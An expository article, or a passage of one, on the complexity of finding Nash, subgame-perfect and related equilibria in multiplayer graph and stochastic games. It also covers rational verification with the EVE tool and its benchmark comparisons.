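The same idea explains why, whenever a discounted-sum game has no suitable equilibrium, an algorithm can confirm this. The algorithm extends all finite paths step by step and discards a path when the remaining rewards are too small to bring a player's payoff within the thresholds or up to what that player could have guaranteed. If no suitable equilibrium exists, every play eventually fails one of these tests. Since each vertex has finitely many outgoing edges, the algorithm then discards all paths after finitely many steps.

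If the discount factor λ is 1/n for a whole number n, the problem is decidable, because a finite automaton can compare the discounted sums of two plays.

### When chance decides some moves

In a stochastic game, some vertices belong to chance, which chooses the next vertex with fixed probabilities. A player's payoff is their probability of winning. Ummels and Wojtczak (2011) prove in *The Complexity of Nash Equilibria in Stochastic Multiplayer Games* that it is undecidable whether such a game has an equilibrium in which player 0 wins with probability 1. This holds for both pure and mixed strategies, even if each player wins exactly when the token reaches one of certain vertices that it can never leave. The problem is also not recursively enumerable.

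The proof uses incentives to force a player to use an exact probability. In one example, player 0 wins by moving the token to either of two final vertices, L or R. Player 1 also wins at L, and player 2 also wins at R. Before player 0 moves, players 1 and 2 can each quit. If either quits, that player wins with probability 1/2 and player 0 loses.

If player 0 chooses L with probability p, player 1 stays only if p ≥ 1/2, and player 2 stays only if 1 − p ≥ 1/2. Player 0 can therefore win with probability 1 in an equilibrium only if p = 1/2.

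The undecidability proof represents a counter with value i by the probability 1/2^i. Player 0 sets these probabilities, and player 1 chooses the next instruction. Eight other players check the counters. At each step, the token moves to the next instruction with probability 1/2 and to each of two small games, one per counter, with probability 1/4. Player 0 wins whenever one of these small games ends.

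Player 0 can produce the probability 1/2^i even with a pure strategy. In the small game, they wait while chance tosses a fair coin, and each toss may end the game. If the game is still going after i tosses, which happens with probability 1/2^i, they move the token to a particular vertex.

At each step, two of the checking players watch each counter. One can quit and receive 1/3, and the other can quit and receive 1/6. If neither quits, exactly one of them wins whenever the small game for their counter ends, so their probabilities of winning add up to 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + … = 1/2. Since 1/3 + 1/6 is also 1/2, both players are willing to stay only if their probabilities of winning are exactly 1/3 and 1/6, respectively.

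These exact payoffs force player 0 to update the counters correctly. Let c be the probability that represents a counter at one step, and d the probability at the next step. If the instruction adds 1 to the counter, the checking player who should receive 1/3 wins during these two steps with probability

(1/4)(1 − c/4) + d/8.

The token survives both steps with probability 1/4, and the player must then still expect 1/3, so the two steps must contribute 1/3 − 1/12 = 1/4, which gives d = c/2. Halving the probability adds 1 to the counter. For example, when the counter increases from 3 to 4, the probability falls from 1/8 to 1/16.

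Subtracting 1 from a counter doubles its probability. A counter at 0 has probability 1, so no player can subtract 1 from it, because the new probability would have to be 2. If player 1 claims that a counter is 0, its new probability is fixed at 1, and a checking player would quit unless the old probability was also 1.

If the machine runs forever, one of the small games ends with probability 1, and player 0 wins. If the machine halts, the token can get stuck at the halting instruction, where player 0 loses. The required equilibrium therefore exists exactly when the machine runs forever. No algorithm can confirm this for every machine that runs forever, so the problem is not recursively enumerable.

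Most plays are very short, and the token reaches the twentieth instruction only about twice in a million plays. The players' strategies still have to cover the whole infinite computation. If the machine keeps adding 1 to a counter, player 0 has to produce 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which requires infinite memory.

Ummels and Wojtczak show that the problem remains undecidable for 14 players if players may use only finite memory. With pure finite-memory strategies, however, an algorithm can confirm every yes-answer by trying all such strategies in turn. The main undecidability result applies to games with ten or more players, or nine or more if strategies are pure. They considered it plausible that the problem is decidable for two players.

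### When only the players randomise

Mixed strategies can make the problem undecidable even when the game has no chance moves. In their paper on long-run averages, Ummels and Wojtczak prove that the constrained problem for mixed strategies is not recursively enumerable in such turn-based games with 14 players in which only vertices that the token can never leave have nonzero rewards. If the players move simultaneously, the same is true even without constraints on the payoffs.

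The proof uses almost the same simulation, but player 0 now has to toss the coins that chance tossed before. Four additional players make sure these coins are fair. For example, if player 0 continues the simulation with probability p, one player expects a payoff of 3 − 2p but can quit for 2, while another expects 2p but can quit for 1. One of them will quit unless p = 1/2.

With pure strategies, the constrained problem for these games is in P. The token either ends at a vertex with a nonzero reward or never reaches one, so an algorithm can check each of the few possible payoff vectors.

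This is consistent with the earlier result that randomising adds nothing with thresholds of 0 and 1, because that result covers only games in which each player either wins or loses. Here, the players who check the simulation can receive several different rewards, and they compare their average reward with what they would get by quitting.

### What makes the problem decidable again

Several restrictions on strategies, payoffs or players' attitudes to risk make the problem decidable again.

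If players may use only pure memoryless strategies, an algorithm can guess one edge for each of the players' vertices, calculate each player's probability of winning, and check whether any player could do better by changing strategy alone. Ummels and Wojtczak prove that this restricted problem is NP-complete for all the standard prefix-independent objectives, and it is NP-hard even with only two players.

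Stationary strategies also have no memory, but they may randomise. Restricting players to them can rule out equilibria in which a player has to remember who deviated. Suppose player 0 wins if players 1 and 2 both let the token pass, but either of them can send it to a vertex where player 0 chooses which of them wins. With memory, player 0 can choose the player who did not deviate, so neither gains by deviating. With a stationary strategy, player 0 must use the same probabilities whoever deviated, so at least one of players 1 and 2 has a positive chance of winning and would deviate.

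There are infinitely many stationary strategies, but an algorithm can describe the required equilibrium by equations and inequalities with real variables for the probabilities and payoffs. Polynomial memory is enough to decide whether a solution exists. The same method works if the players may use a fixed number of memory states.

The solutions may involve irrational numbers. In a four-player example by Ummels and Wojtczak, the highest payoff that player 3 can receive in a stationary equilibrium where player 0 always wins is √p, where p is one of the game's chance probabilities. For p = 1/2, this payoff is about 0.71, and player 0 must keep the token in the game with probability 2 − √2, or about 0.59.

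Ummels and Wojtczak combine games of this kind to show that the stationary problem is at least as hard as deciding whether a sum of square roots is at least a given whole number. The sum can be so close to the whole number that an algorithm needs a great many decimal places to tell them apart. When they wrote the paper, it was not known whether this square-root problem was in NP.

Allowing small errors avoids the need for exact values. The 2025 paper *ε-Stationary Nash Equilibria in Multi-player Stochastic Graph Games* gives an algorithm for games that have a stationary equilibrium within the thresholds. The algorithm finds stationary strategies from which no player can gain more than ε by deviating, with payoffs at most ε outside the thresholds. It runs in nondeterministic polynomial time with an NP oracle.

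Another restriction is to specify, for each player, whether they must win with probability 1 or lose with probability 1. The test for equilibrium outcomes then works almost as it does in games without chance. The players need a joint strategy that produces the required results and keeps play out of any vertex from which a player who must lose could guarantee a positive probability of winning. Pure strategies with finite memory are enough.

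To check this, an algorithm deletes the vertices where a loser could guarantee such a chance, along with any others from which random moves might lead to them. It then treats all the players as a single player and looks for sets of vertices where the token can stay forever and the right players win. The answer is yes if this single player can reach such sets with probability 1.

The problem is solvable in polynomial time for Büchi and co-Büchi objectives. It is NP-complete for Streett objectives, complete for P with parallel NP queries for Rabin objectives, and PSPACE-complete for Muller objectives with colours. Ummels and Wojtczak showed that a polynomial-time algorithm for two-player parity games would also put the parity case in P. Nobody knew of such an algorithm in 2011, but the November 2026 algorithm of Lu, Xiao and Fang for mean-payoff games also solves parity games in polynomial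 time.

Leaving some players' results open makes the problem much harder in stochastic games than in parity games without chance, where an algorithm can still try every combination of winners and losers. In a stochastic game, a player whose result is open may win with any probability between 0 and 1. The undecidability proof fixes only player 0's result and uses the other players' intermediate probabilities to check the counters.

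Exact probabilities also stop mattering when players have extreme attitudes to risk, meaning that each player cares only about either the worst or the best result that can occur with positive probability. An outcome with probability 1/8 then matters as much as one with probability 1/16, so these probabilities can no longer represent different counter values. Brice proves that the constrained problem is NP-complete if all players have such attitudes, and P-complete if they all care only about the best possible result.

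## Is any Nash equilibrium within the thresholds good enough?

A Nash equilibrium can meet the thresholds and still be a poor plan. It may depend on threats that no player would carry out, or make some players lose when they could have won. Two players may also be able to gain by deviating together. Stronger conditions rule out these cases, but most of these conditions make the decision problem harder.

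### Threats that nobody would carry out

In the losing equilibrium of the five-vertex game, player 1 stays away from v1 because player 2 plans to move from there to c. But player 2 also wants to reach b. If the token did arrive at v1, player 2 would lose by moving to c and win by moving to b, so the threat is hard to believe.

Brice describes a car park with an entrance too narrow for two cars to pass each other. Suppose the drivers agree on who goes first, and that if anyone jumps the queue, all the others will stop driving forever. Nobody gains by jumping the queue, so this is a Nash equilibrium. But the other drivers also want to reach their destinations, so they would be unlikely to stay where they are.

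A strategy profile is a subgame-perfect equilibrium if, after every possible history, the strategies for the rest of the game still form a Nash equilibrium. Reinhard Selten introduced this in 1965. Players can still threaten each other, but only with moves they would have no reason to change when the time came. In the five-vertex game, player 2 must therefore move from v1 to b, and player 1 must move to v1, so only the profile in which both win is subgame-perfect.

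Erich Grädel and Ummels proved that turn-based games with omega-regular objectives always have a subgame-perfect equilibrium. As with Nash equilibria, the difficulty is finding one within the thresholds.

### What each player can demand

The winning-region test for Nash equilibria assumes that the coalition will do anything to stop a deviator. In a subgame-perfect equilibrium, the coalition's members also look after their own interests, which limits how they can punish the deviator. Brice, Jean-François Raskin and Marie van den Bogaard describe these limits with the negotiation function.

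The function works on a table λ of demands, where λ(v) is the least payoff that the owner of v will accept from v onward. A play is consistent with λ if, at every vertex it visits, the owner's payoff is at least λ(v). Suppose player i owns v. The other players choose their strategies so that, after every history these strategies allow, the planned continuation is consistent with λ. Player i may deviate from the plan as often as they like. The new demand is

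nego(λ)(v) = min over the others' permitted strategies of (max over player i's strategies of player i's payoff).

If the others have no permitted strategies, the new demand is +∞, which no play can meet.

We start with no demands and apply the function repeatedly. The first round gives what each player can force against an unrestricted coalition, so the consistent plays are exactly the Nash equilibrium outcomes. Later rounds can only raise the demands, because a player can ask for more when the others won't accept less than their own demands. When a round changes nothing, the table is a fixed point. For parity and mean-payoff games, Brice shows that a play is the outcome of a subgame-perfect equilibrium if and only if it is consistent with some fixed point.

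In the five-vertex game, this takes two rounds, and a third confirms that nothing changes.

| Round | v0 | v1 | a | b | c | Consistent plays from v0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | v0 a a a … and v0 v1 b b b … |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | v0 v1 b b b … |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | v0 v1 b b b … |

The demands in the first round match the winning regions, so player 2 can demand a win at v1 but player 1 can demand nothing at v0. In the second round, player 2's plan must meet that demand, which forces a move to b. Player 1 can then win by moving to v1, so player 1 demands a win at v0, which rules out the play that stays on a.

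### From demands to an algorithm

Brice uses a game between Prover and Challenger to check whether a table λ is a fixed point. The game starts at a vertex v owned by player i. Prover proposes a complete play consistent with λ. Challenger, who acts for player i, either accepts the play or deviates from it at one of player i's vertices. After a deviation, Prover proposes a new play from the vertex the token has moved to. The table is a fixed point if, from every vertex v, Prover can hold player i's payoff to at most λ(v).

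The table from round 1 fails this check at v0. Prover can propose v0 a a a …, but Challenger moves to v1 instead. The only consistent proposal from v1 is v1 b b b …, which gives player 1 a payoff of 1 rather than 0.

In a parity game with n vertices, Prover can propose the same lasso every time the token is on a given vertex. The lasso's stem needs at most n³ + n² steps and its cycle at most n². A certificate for the constrained problem therefore consists of a table of zeros and ones, a list of Prover's lassos for each starting vertex, and a lasso for the outcome. Once Prover's proposals are fixed, only Challenger has choices left, so the checker has to search a graph of polynomial size for a path on which Challenger does too well.

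The constrained problem for subgame-perfect equilibria is therefore NP-complete for parity and co-Büchi objectives, as it is for Nash equilibria. Grädel and Ummels had shown that it was NP-hard, but their algorithm took exponential time. For Büchi objectives, the problem is also in NP, but Brice lists as an open question whether it can be solved in polynomial time.

In parity games, each round after the first must raise at least one demand from 0 to 1, so the process stops after at most n further rounds. In mean-payoff games, the demands can keep rising for ever by smaller and smaller amounts. Brice shows that the least fixed point still has a description of polynomial length, so an algorithm can guess it instead of computing it round by round. The problem is NP-complete for mean-payoff games too. The complexity is the same if each player tolerates missing a gain of up to ε after any history.

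### When only a plain Nash equilibrium exists

Brice relaxes subgame perfection with ε mainly because some mean-payoff games have no subgame-perfect equilibrium, although every mean-payoff game has a Nash equilibrium. For example, suppose two players pass a token back and forth between vertex p, which belongs to player 1, and vertex q, which belongs to player 2. The token starts on p, and either player can stop the game by moving it to a final vertex instead.

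| What happens | Player 1's payoff | Player 2's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever stops | 2 | 0 |
| Player 1 stops | 1 | 2 |
| Player 2 stops | 0 | 1 |

In one Nash equilibrium, player 1 stops at once because player 2 threatens to stop at q. The negotiation function shows why no subgame-perfect equilibrium exists:

1. Each player can get 1 by stopping, so both demand 1 on their own vertex.
2. Only a play that player 1 stops meets both demands once the token has visited p and q. Player 2 can therefore pass the token back and count on player 1 to stop, so player 2 now demands 2.
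3. Player 2 will then never stop, because stopping gives player 2 only 1. Player 1 can go on for ever and demands 2 as well.
4. No play gives both players 2, so nobody can meet the demands.

Subgame-perfect equilibria can also be harder to find. In games where players want to reach a target as soon as possible, deciding whether one exists within given thresholds is PSPACE-complete, even if every step has the same weight. *As Soon as Possible but Rationally* describes subgame-perfect equilibria as the better model of rational behaviour, but starts with Nash equilibria because they are easier to handle. With Nash equilibria, its cooperative synthesis problem is NP-complete. In energy games, the constrained problem is undecidable for both kinds of equilibrium. An algorithm can confirm every yes-answer for Nash equilibria, but Brice leaves open whether one can do so for subgame-perfect equilibria.

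### Allowing only finitely many changes

*Constrained existence problem for weak subgame perfect equilibria with ω-regular Boolean objectives* (Brihaye, Goeminne and colleagues, 2018) studies a less demanding condition, the weak subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which no player can gain after any history by changing their strategy at only finitely many histories. Such an equilibrium always exists when each player either wins or loses.

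A weak subgame-perfect equilibrium may not be a Nash equilibrium. In part of an example by Brihaye and colleagues, a player moves the token between s and t and can also move it from t to a sink. The player wants to visit s infinitely often but plans to move to the sink whenever the token is on t. Changing this decision finitely many times only postpones the move to the sink. The player would have to change it infinitely often to win, but the definition only covers finitely many changes.

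With reachability objectives, the weak and ordinary concepts coincide. If a deviation takes a player to their target, only the changes made before reaching the target matter, and there are finitely many of them.

The algorithm for prefix-independent objectives labels each vertex with the payoff vectors of all plays from that vertex and then removes labels. It removes a label z from a vertex v if the player who owns v can move to a vertex where every remaining label gives that player more than z does. It also removes z from any other vertex where every play with payoff z passes through a vertex that has lost z.

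In the five-vertex game, v0 and v1 both start with the labels (0,0) and (1,1). The only label of b is (1,1), so (0,0) is removed from v1. It is then removed from v0 too, because player 1 could move to v1. In the example with the sink, however, t keeps the losing label because s has the same one.

For k players and n vertices, the resulting certificate contains at most kn + 1 lassos of at most 2n² steps each. One lasso is the outcome, and each of the others shows what happens after a particular player has moved to a particular vertex. Whenever a player could leave one of these lassos, the checker verifies that the player would do no better on the lasso that follows. This method doesn't require computing winning regions, which explains why some objectives become easier than for Nash equilibria.

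| Objective | Nash equilibrium | Weak subgame-perfect equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Reachability, safety | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Büchi | P-complete | P-complete |
| Co-Büchi, parity, Streett | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Rabin | In P with parallel NP queries; NP-hard and coNP-hard | NP-complete |
| Muller, with colours | PSPACE-complete | NP-complete |
| Muller, with an explicit list | In P | P-complete |

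Brihaye and colleagues placed the Büchi case in NP, and Goeminne (2020) later proved that it is P-complete. The table's other entries for weak equilibria come from Brihaye and colleagues, who also showed that the problem can be solved in polynomial time for every objective listed if the number of players is fixed.

The problem becomes harder for reachability and safety objectives because the response to a deviation must be in the interest of the players who carry it out. Their interests depend on which players have already won or lost, and there can be exponentially many combinations. The PSPACE-completeness results for these two objectives also hold for ordinary subgame-perfect equilibria.

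### Looking for the best equilibrium

An equilibrium with credible threats can still have few winners. We can find a maximal equilibrium by raising the lower thresholds one player at a time, but the result depends on the order. Suppose player 0, who wins every play, can move the token to a vertex where player 1 wins or to one where players 2 and 3 win. Every play is an equilibrium outcome. If we raise player 1's threshold first, we end with two winners, players 0 and 1, although players 0, 2 and 3 all win in another equilibrium.

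To maximise the number of winners, we can ask whether some equilibrium has at least w winners and use binary search to find the largest w. With 30 players, five such questions are enough. For games with simultaneous moves, Bhaduri proves lower bounds that match the known upper bounds for reachability, safety, co-Büchi and Muller objectives. For parity objectives, Bhaduri shows only that the question is NP-hard.

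For turn-based Büchi games, Ummels's algorithm can answer the question with little extra work. We run it without thresholds until no component loses any more vertices. The winners of any equilibrium also win on one of the remaining components that the token can safely reach, so we only need to count the winners on each of these.

A stricter requirement is Pareto-optimality. An equilibrium is Pareto-optimal in Bhaduri's sense if no play, whether or not it is an equilibrium outcome, has all the same winners and at least one more. Even a maximal equilibrium may not be Pareto-optimal. In the following game, player 3 first moves the token to l, owned by player 2, or to r, owned by player 1. The owner of the vertex reached then chooses between two final vertices.

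| Play | Winners | Equilibrium outcome? |
|---|---|---|
| Through l to w | Players 1 and 3 | No: player 2 would move to x |
| Through l to x | Player 2 | Yes |
| Through r to y | Players 2 and 3 | No: player 1 would move to z |
| Through r to z | Player 1 | Yes |

Each equilibrium has a single winner, but there is another play that both this winner and player 3 win. So no equilibrium of this game is Pareto-optimal.

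For some objectives, we can decide whether a Pareto-optimal equilibrium exists by asking threshold questions:

- With Büchi objectives, touring a whole component for ever gives at least as many winners as any other play that stays in it. At most n sets of winners can therefore be Pareto-optimal. We find the largest ones and ask one threshold question about each, which takes polynomial time.
- With co-Büchi or parity objectives in turn-based games, an algorithm can guess the payoff vector z and ask for an equilibrium with x = y = z. For each loser, it then checks that no play satisfies the objectives of that player and all the winners. Both steps take polynomial time, so the problem is in NP.
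- With reachability or safety objectives, checking whether a play has an additional winner is itself a hard problem. The same method then needs an NP algorithm with access to a solver for NP problems.

Bhaduri gives a better upper bound for reachability and safety, polynomial time with an NP oracle, but the argument has a gap. The method finds the largest number of winners in any equilibrium and then checks whether some play has more. Suppose player 1 chooses between a vertex where only player 1 wins and one where only players 2 and 3 win. The equilibrium in which player 1 wins is Pareto-optimal, but the other play has more winners, so the method would wrongly report that no equilibrium is Pareto-optimal.

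Bhaduri's NP-hardness proofs for Pareto-optimality have a different problem. For reachability, safety and co-Büchi objectives, they use games in which one player makes every move and always wins. Every play is then an equilibrium outcome, so a Pareto-optimal equilibrium exists whether or not the formula in the reduction is satisfiable.

Bhaduri takes the name "relevant equilibria" from *On Relevant Equilibria in Reachability Games*, which applied both criteria to turn-based games where players want to reach their targets quickly. In such games, a threshold can act as a deadline. If we make each player's deadline as early as possible, one player after another, we find an equilibrium such that no other equilibrium is better for one player without being worse for another.

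### When groups deviate together

A Nash equilibrium only has to withstand deviations by one player at a time. In the five-vertex game, the two losing players could both win by changing their strategies together. A strong equilibrium rules this out because no group of players can deviate in a way that benefits its members.

Groups may also deviate to hurt another player. Suppose player 1 can end the game at a vertex where everyone wins or pass the token to player 2. Player 2 can then move it to the same final vertex or to another one, where players 1 and 2 win and player 3 loses. If both plan to move to the vertex where everyone wins, this is a Nash equilibrium, and even a subgame-perfect one. But players 1 and 2 can deviate together and make player 3 lose while still winning themselves.

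Brice proposes strong secure equilibria for protocols between agents who do not trust each other, particularly in digital security. In such an equilibrium, any group whose deviation harms an outsider also harms at least one of its own members. The plan in which all three players win is therefore not a strong secure equilibrium. If players 1 and 2 instead plan from the start to make player 3 lose, the plan does qualify, because player 3 already loses and no deviation can make it worse off.

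The losing equilibrium of the five-vertex game satisfies this condition for the same reason. The condition protects winners from harm but doesn't help losers who could do better, so thresholds are still needed to specify who should win.

Brice uses another game between Prover and Challenger to decide whether a strong secure equilibrium exists. Prover proposes one edge at a time, and Challenger accepts it or chooses a different one. Each time Challenger chooses a different edge, the player who owns the current vertex joins the set of deviators. Challenger wins if some player who should have won now loses, while every deviator who should have won still wins. If nobody deviates, Prover has to produce the required payoffs.

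With 20 players, there are more than a million possible sets of deviators. But a player who joins the set never leaves it, so the set can grow at most 20 times during a play. A recursive algorithm can examine the possible next deviators one at a time and reuse the same memory for each, so the constrained problem for parity games is in PSPACE.

The problem is PSPACE-complete, and Brice proves hardness even for co-Büchi objectives. The proof encodes a formula whose variables two players, Solver and Opponent, take turns setting. Each variable has one player for the value true and one for the value false. In the planned play everyone wins, but Solver can form a group with one player per variable and try to make Opponent lose. The group's members represent an assignment of truth values, and at least one of them loses if the assignment makes a clause false. The group can therefore make Opponent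 lose without any member losing only if Solver can make the formula true whatever values Opponent chooses.

If a separate parity automaton defines each player's objective, the game must also track the state of every automaton, and the problem becomes EXPTIME-complete.

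## How is the problem used to verify systems of self-interested agents?

Thresholds specify who wins, but people who run a system often care about other properties, such as whether two robots ever collide. Rational verification means checking whether such a property, called the specification, holds when the players play a Nash equilibrium. The E-Nash problem is to decide whether it holds in some equilibrium, and the A-Nash problem is to decide whether it holds in every one.

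Model checking, the standard method of verification, tests whether the specification holds on every run, or play, of a system. This can be too strict when the components have their own goals. *Automated Temporal Equilibrium Analysis* argues that it doesn't matter if the specification fails on runs that occur only when some agent makes an irrational choice. Reasoning from goals can also be more practical. As Brice, Raskin and van den Bogaard (2023) point out in *Rational Verification and Checking for Nash and Subgame-perfect Equilibria in Graph Games*, it can be impossible to model exactly how a human or a complex robot behaves, but easier to identify what they want.

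The five-vertex game has three plays, and two of them, v0 a a a … and v0 v1 b b b …, are equilibrium outcomes. The table compares the questions for two specifications.

| Does it hold | "The token visits b" | "The token never visits c" |
|---|---|---|
| on every run? | No | No |
| in every equilibrium? | No | Yes |
| in some equilibrium? | Yes | Yes |

### Adding a player who only watches

We can answer both equilibrium questions with an algorithm for the constrained existence problem. We add a player s, the observer, who owns no vertex and whose objective is the specification. She has no choices, so she cannot deviate, and she doesn't affect the other players' options or objectives. The new game therefore has the same equilibria as the old one, with one more entry in each payoff vector.

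- To find out whether the specification holds in some equilibrium, we require the observer to win (x_s = y_s = 1) and leave all other results open.
- To find out whether it holds in every equilibrium, we look for a counterexample by requiring her to lose (x_s = y_s = 0). The specification holds in every equilibrium exactly when the answer is no.

For the specification "the token visits b", the observer is a third player with the reachability target {b}. The two equilibrium outcomes now have payoff vectors (0,0,0) and (1,1,1). With x = (0,0,1) and y = (1,1,1), the answer is yes, so the specification holds in some equilibrium. With x = (0,0,0) and y = (1,1,0), the answer is also yes, because the equilibrium play v0 a a a … never visits b. The specification therefore does not hold in every equilibrium.

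We can also keep thresholds for the original players, for example to check whether the specification holds in every equilibrium where player 1 wins.

In turn-based parity games, deciding whether the specification holds in some equilibrium is NP-complete. Deciding whether it holds in every equilibrium is coNP-complete, because the answer is yes exactly when no equilibrium violates the specification. Brice uses "rational verification" only for questions about every equilibrium, but notes that other authors also use it for the constrained existence problem itself.

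### Goals written in temporal logic

Engineers often write goals and specifications in linear temporal logic (LTL). Its formulas combine facts about the current state with operators such as G ("always"), F ("eventually") and X ("at the next step"). For example, G(request → F answer) means that every request eventually gets an answer, and GF p means that p is true infinitely often, which is a Büchi objective.

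As with other omega-regular objectives, an algorithm can translate each LTL goal into a deterministic parity automaton. The resulting parity game has the same equilibria but can be enormous, because the automaton for a goal of length m can have about 2^(2^m) states.

An example shows why a deterministic automaton can need so many states. Suppose a player wants a certain signal to be followed by an n-bit word that has already appeared. An LTL formula of length roughly n² can express this. The automaton has to record which of the 2^n possible words have appeared, so it needs a state for each of the 2^(2^n) sets of words, which is more than four billion states for n = 5.

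A nondeterministic automaton can guess which word will come back and store only that word. This is enough for model checking, which looks for a single run that violates the specification. But in a game, the guess would have to be right whatever the other players did later, so the algorithm needs a deterministic automaton to find the winning regions.

LTL model checking is PSPACE-complete, while both forms of rational verification with LTL goals are complete for doubly exponential time. The algorithm in *Automated Temporal Equilibrium Analysis* takes time polynomial in the number of states, exponential in the number of players and doubly exponential in the length of the goals. A polynomial algorithm for two-player parity games would not remove the doubly exponential running time, because the parity game is itself doubly exponential in size.

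### Simpler goals

The doubly exponential cost comes from the players' goals, not from the specification. Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues (2022), in *On the Complexity of Rational Verification*, show this by restricting each in turn. They use a fragment of LTL called GR(1), whose formulas have the form

(GF ψ_1 ∧ … ∧ GF ψ_m) → (GF θ_1 ∧ … ∧ GF θ_n).

If every assumption ψ holds infinitely often, then every guarantee θ must too. For example, a component might be required to keep updating three files as long as the network keeps delivering messages and the client keeps acknowledging them.

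| Players' goals | Specification | Does it hold in some equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|
| LTL | LTL | Complete for doubly exponential time |
| GR(1) | LTL | PSPACE-complete |
| GR(1) | GR(1) | Polynomial time for a fixed number of players |
| Long-run average | LTL | PSPACE-complete |
| Long-run average | GR(1) | NP-complete |

For GR(1) goals, two counters replace the large automaton. One advances when the next assumption on its list holds, the other when the next guarantee does, and each restarts at the end of its list. The player wins if the second counter completes infinitely many rounds or the first completes only finitely many, which is a Streett objective with a single pair. With m assumptions and n guarantees, the counters turn each vertex into (m + 1)(n + 1) copies, or 12 in the example, where m = 2 and n = 3. An algorithm can then find the player's winning region in polynomial time.

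The algorithm then tries every set of winners, as for parity games, and looks for a suitable path that also satisfies the specification. With an LTL specification, finding this path is ordinary model checking, which explains the PSPACE bound. The problem is at least as hard as LTL model checking, because when every player's goal is always true, every run is an equilibrium outcome.

With a GR(1) specification, the algorithm runs all the players' counters together, so five players with 12 copies each give 12^5 = 248,832 copies of each state. Gutierrez and colleagues call the problem fixed-parameter tractable in the number of players. Their bound gives polynomial time for any fixed number of players, but it does not prove fixed-parameter tractability in the usual sense, because the number of players appears in the exponent.

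When players want a high long-run average payoff, the algorithm again uses linear inequalities to find a suitable path. A GR(1) specification holds if the play eventually stops visiting one of the assumptions or keeps visiting all the guarantees. With m assumptions, the algorithm therefore solves at most m + 1 systems of inequalities for each guess of the payoffs the players can demand.

### The tool EVE

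*Automated Temporal Equilibrium Analysis* also presents a program called EVE, the Equilibrium Verification Environment. The user describes each agent as a module that controls some Boolean variables, with rules for how it may change them, and gives each module an LTL goal. EVE then works as follows:

1. It translates the goals into nondeterministic Büchi automata and these into deterministic parity automata.
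2. It combines the automata with the modules to form one large parity game.
3. For each player, it solves a two-player parity game to find the states where the others can stop that player from winning.
4. It goes through the possible sets of winners. For each set, it deletes the states and joint moves from which a loser could gain by deviating.
5. It searches what is left for a path on which all the chosen winners reach their goals and, if the user has given a specification, the specification holds.
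6. If it finds such a path, it can combine it with the punishing strategies from step 3 to produce a strategy for every player.

To check a specification in every equilibrium, EVE runs the same procedure on its negation. If it finds an equilibrium, this is a counterexample.

EVE's modules move simultaneously, but their strategies can depend on the other players' actions. Every player therefore knows who deviated, so EVE doesn't need the suspect game. In one test, a three-player game had an equilibrium only if players could see each other's actions. EVE found one, while Praline and MCMAS, which assume that players see only the states, correctly found none.

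The developers compared the speed of the three tools on two models of distributed systems:

- In a gossip protocol, several servers hold copies of the same data. Each server alternates between serving clients and exchanging updates with other servers, and wants to exchange updates infinitely often.
- In a voting protocol, players take turns to request access to a data item while the others vote on the request. Each player wants their own requests granted infinitely often.

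The table gives some running times, in seconds, on an ordinary desktop computer. Each entry lists the times for deciding whether any equilibrium exists, whether some equilibrium meets a specification, and whether every equilibrium meets one. A dash means that the tool did not finish within two hours.

| System | Players | EVE | Praline | MCMAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gossip | 4 | 0.4; 3.5; 1.4 | 0.8; 548; 549 | 761; 3,258; 3,273 |
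| Gossip | 6 | 17; 634; 336 | 255; –; – | –; –; – |
| Gossip | 8 | 4,697; –; – | –; –; – | –; –; – |
| Voting | 5 | 1.4; 2.7; 2.9 | 6.9; 1,547; 1,555 | 1,729; 6,591; – |
| Voting | 8 | 167; 486; 747 | –; –; – | –; –; – |

The first number in each entry gives the fairest comparison. Praline and MCMAS cannot check specifications directly, so the developers added two players who each choose a bit. Both win if the specification holds. If it fails, one wins when the bits are equal and the other when they differ, as in matching pennies, so an equilibrium exists only if the specification holds. The extra players also make the game larger.

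These examples test speed better than they show why rational verification is useful. One gossip specification is that at least one server returns to serving clients infinitely often. In the model, whenever two or more servers exchange updates, they all return to serving clients at the next step. The specification therefore holds on every run, so a model checker would have been enough to verify it.

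A property the developers list for verification in the voting protocol is that every player's requests are granted infinitely often in every equilibrium. This is false under the rules they describe. If everybody always votes no, no player can gain by voting differently, because players don't vote on their own requests. This is therefore an equilibrium, but only the last player in the queue, whose request goes through automatically, ever gets access.

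A third experiment is closer to the intended use. Two robots start in opposite corners of a grid with obstacles and must move at every step. Each robot's goal is to reach the opposite corner, and the specification is that they never collide. Whether a safe equilibrium exists depends on the layout, because a robot may need two free squares to move between while the other passes.

EVE took an average of 1.6 seconds to look for a safe equilibrium on 4 × 4 grids and 22.5 seconds on 5 × 5 grids. The larger grid needs three bits per coordinate instead of two. The formula for "no collision" compares the robots' positions bit by bit, so the extra bit makes its automaton grow suddenly. In general, translating formulas and modules into a parity game was slow compared with finding an equilibrium in that game.

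### Strategy Logic

Another approach is to describe the equilibrium itself in a logical formula. Strategy Logic, introduced by Chatterjee and colleagues, extends temporal logic with the phrases "there is a strategy" and "for every strategy". The E-Nash problem becomes a formula with the following meaning:

There are strategies σ_1, …, σ_k such that the specification holds and, for every player i, if some strategy τ achieves i's goal against the others' strategies, then σ_i achieves it too.

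The same language can express many other conditions, such as subgame-perfect equilibria or deviations by groups, without a new algorithm for each. However, each switch between "there is" and "for every" can add another exponential to the running time, and no fixed number of exponentials bounds the running time for the whole logic.

MCMAS avoids this computation by considering only memoryless strategies, so it can miss equilibria. In one 12-state game, EVE and Praline found an equilibrium that needs memory, while MCMAS reported that the game had none.

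### Is a given plan an equilibrium?

Sometimes the strategies already exist, for example in a written protocol, and we only want to know whether any player has a reason to deviate from them. Brice and colleagues describe the whole strategy profile with one finite automaton, which reads the vertices the token visits and outputs each player's next move.

The algorithm searches a graph that represents two plays at once, the planned play and one in which a single player i deviates. Each position stores i and the current vertex and automaton state of each play. The profile is not an equilibrium exactly when some path through this graph gives player i a better payoff in the deviating play than in the planned one. For k players, n vertices and q automaton states, the graph has at most about k(qn)² positions. With parity objectives, the algorithm looks for a path on which player i loses the planned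 play and wins the deviating one, which takes polynomial time.

To check whether the profile is subgame-perfect, the search may move the token anywhere before it starts comparing the two plays. In the five-vertex game, suppose player 1 moves to a and player 2 would move from v1 to c. This profile passes the Nash check because player 1 still loses after deviating to v1. It is not subgame-perfect, because the search can start comparing at v1, where player 2 wins by moving to b instead of c.

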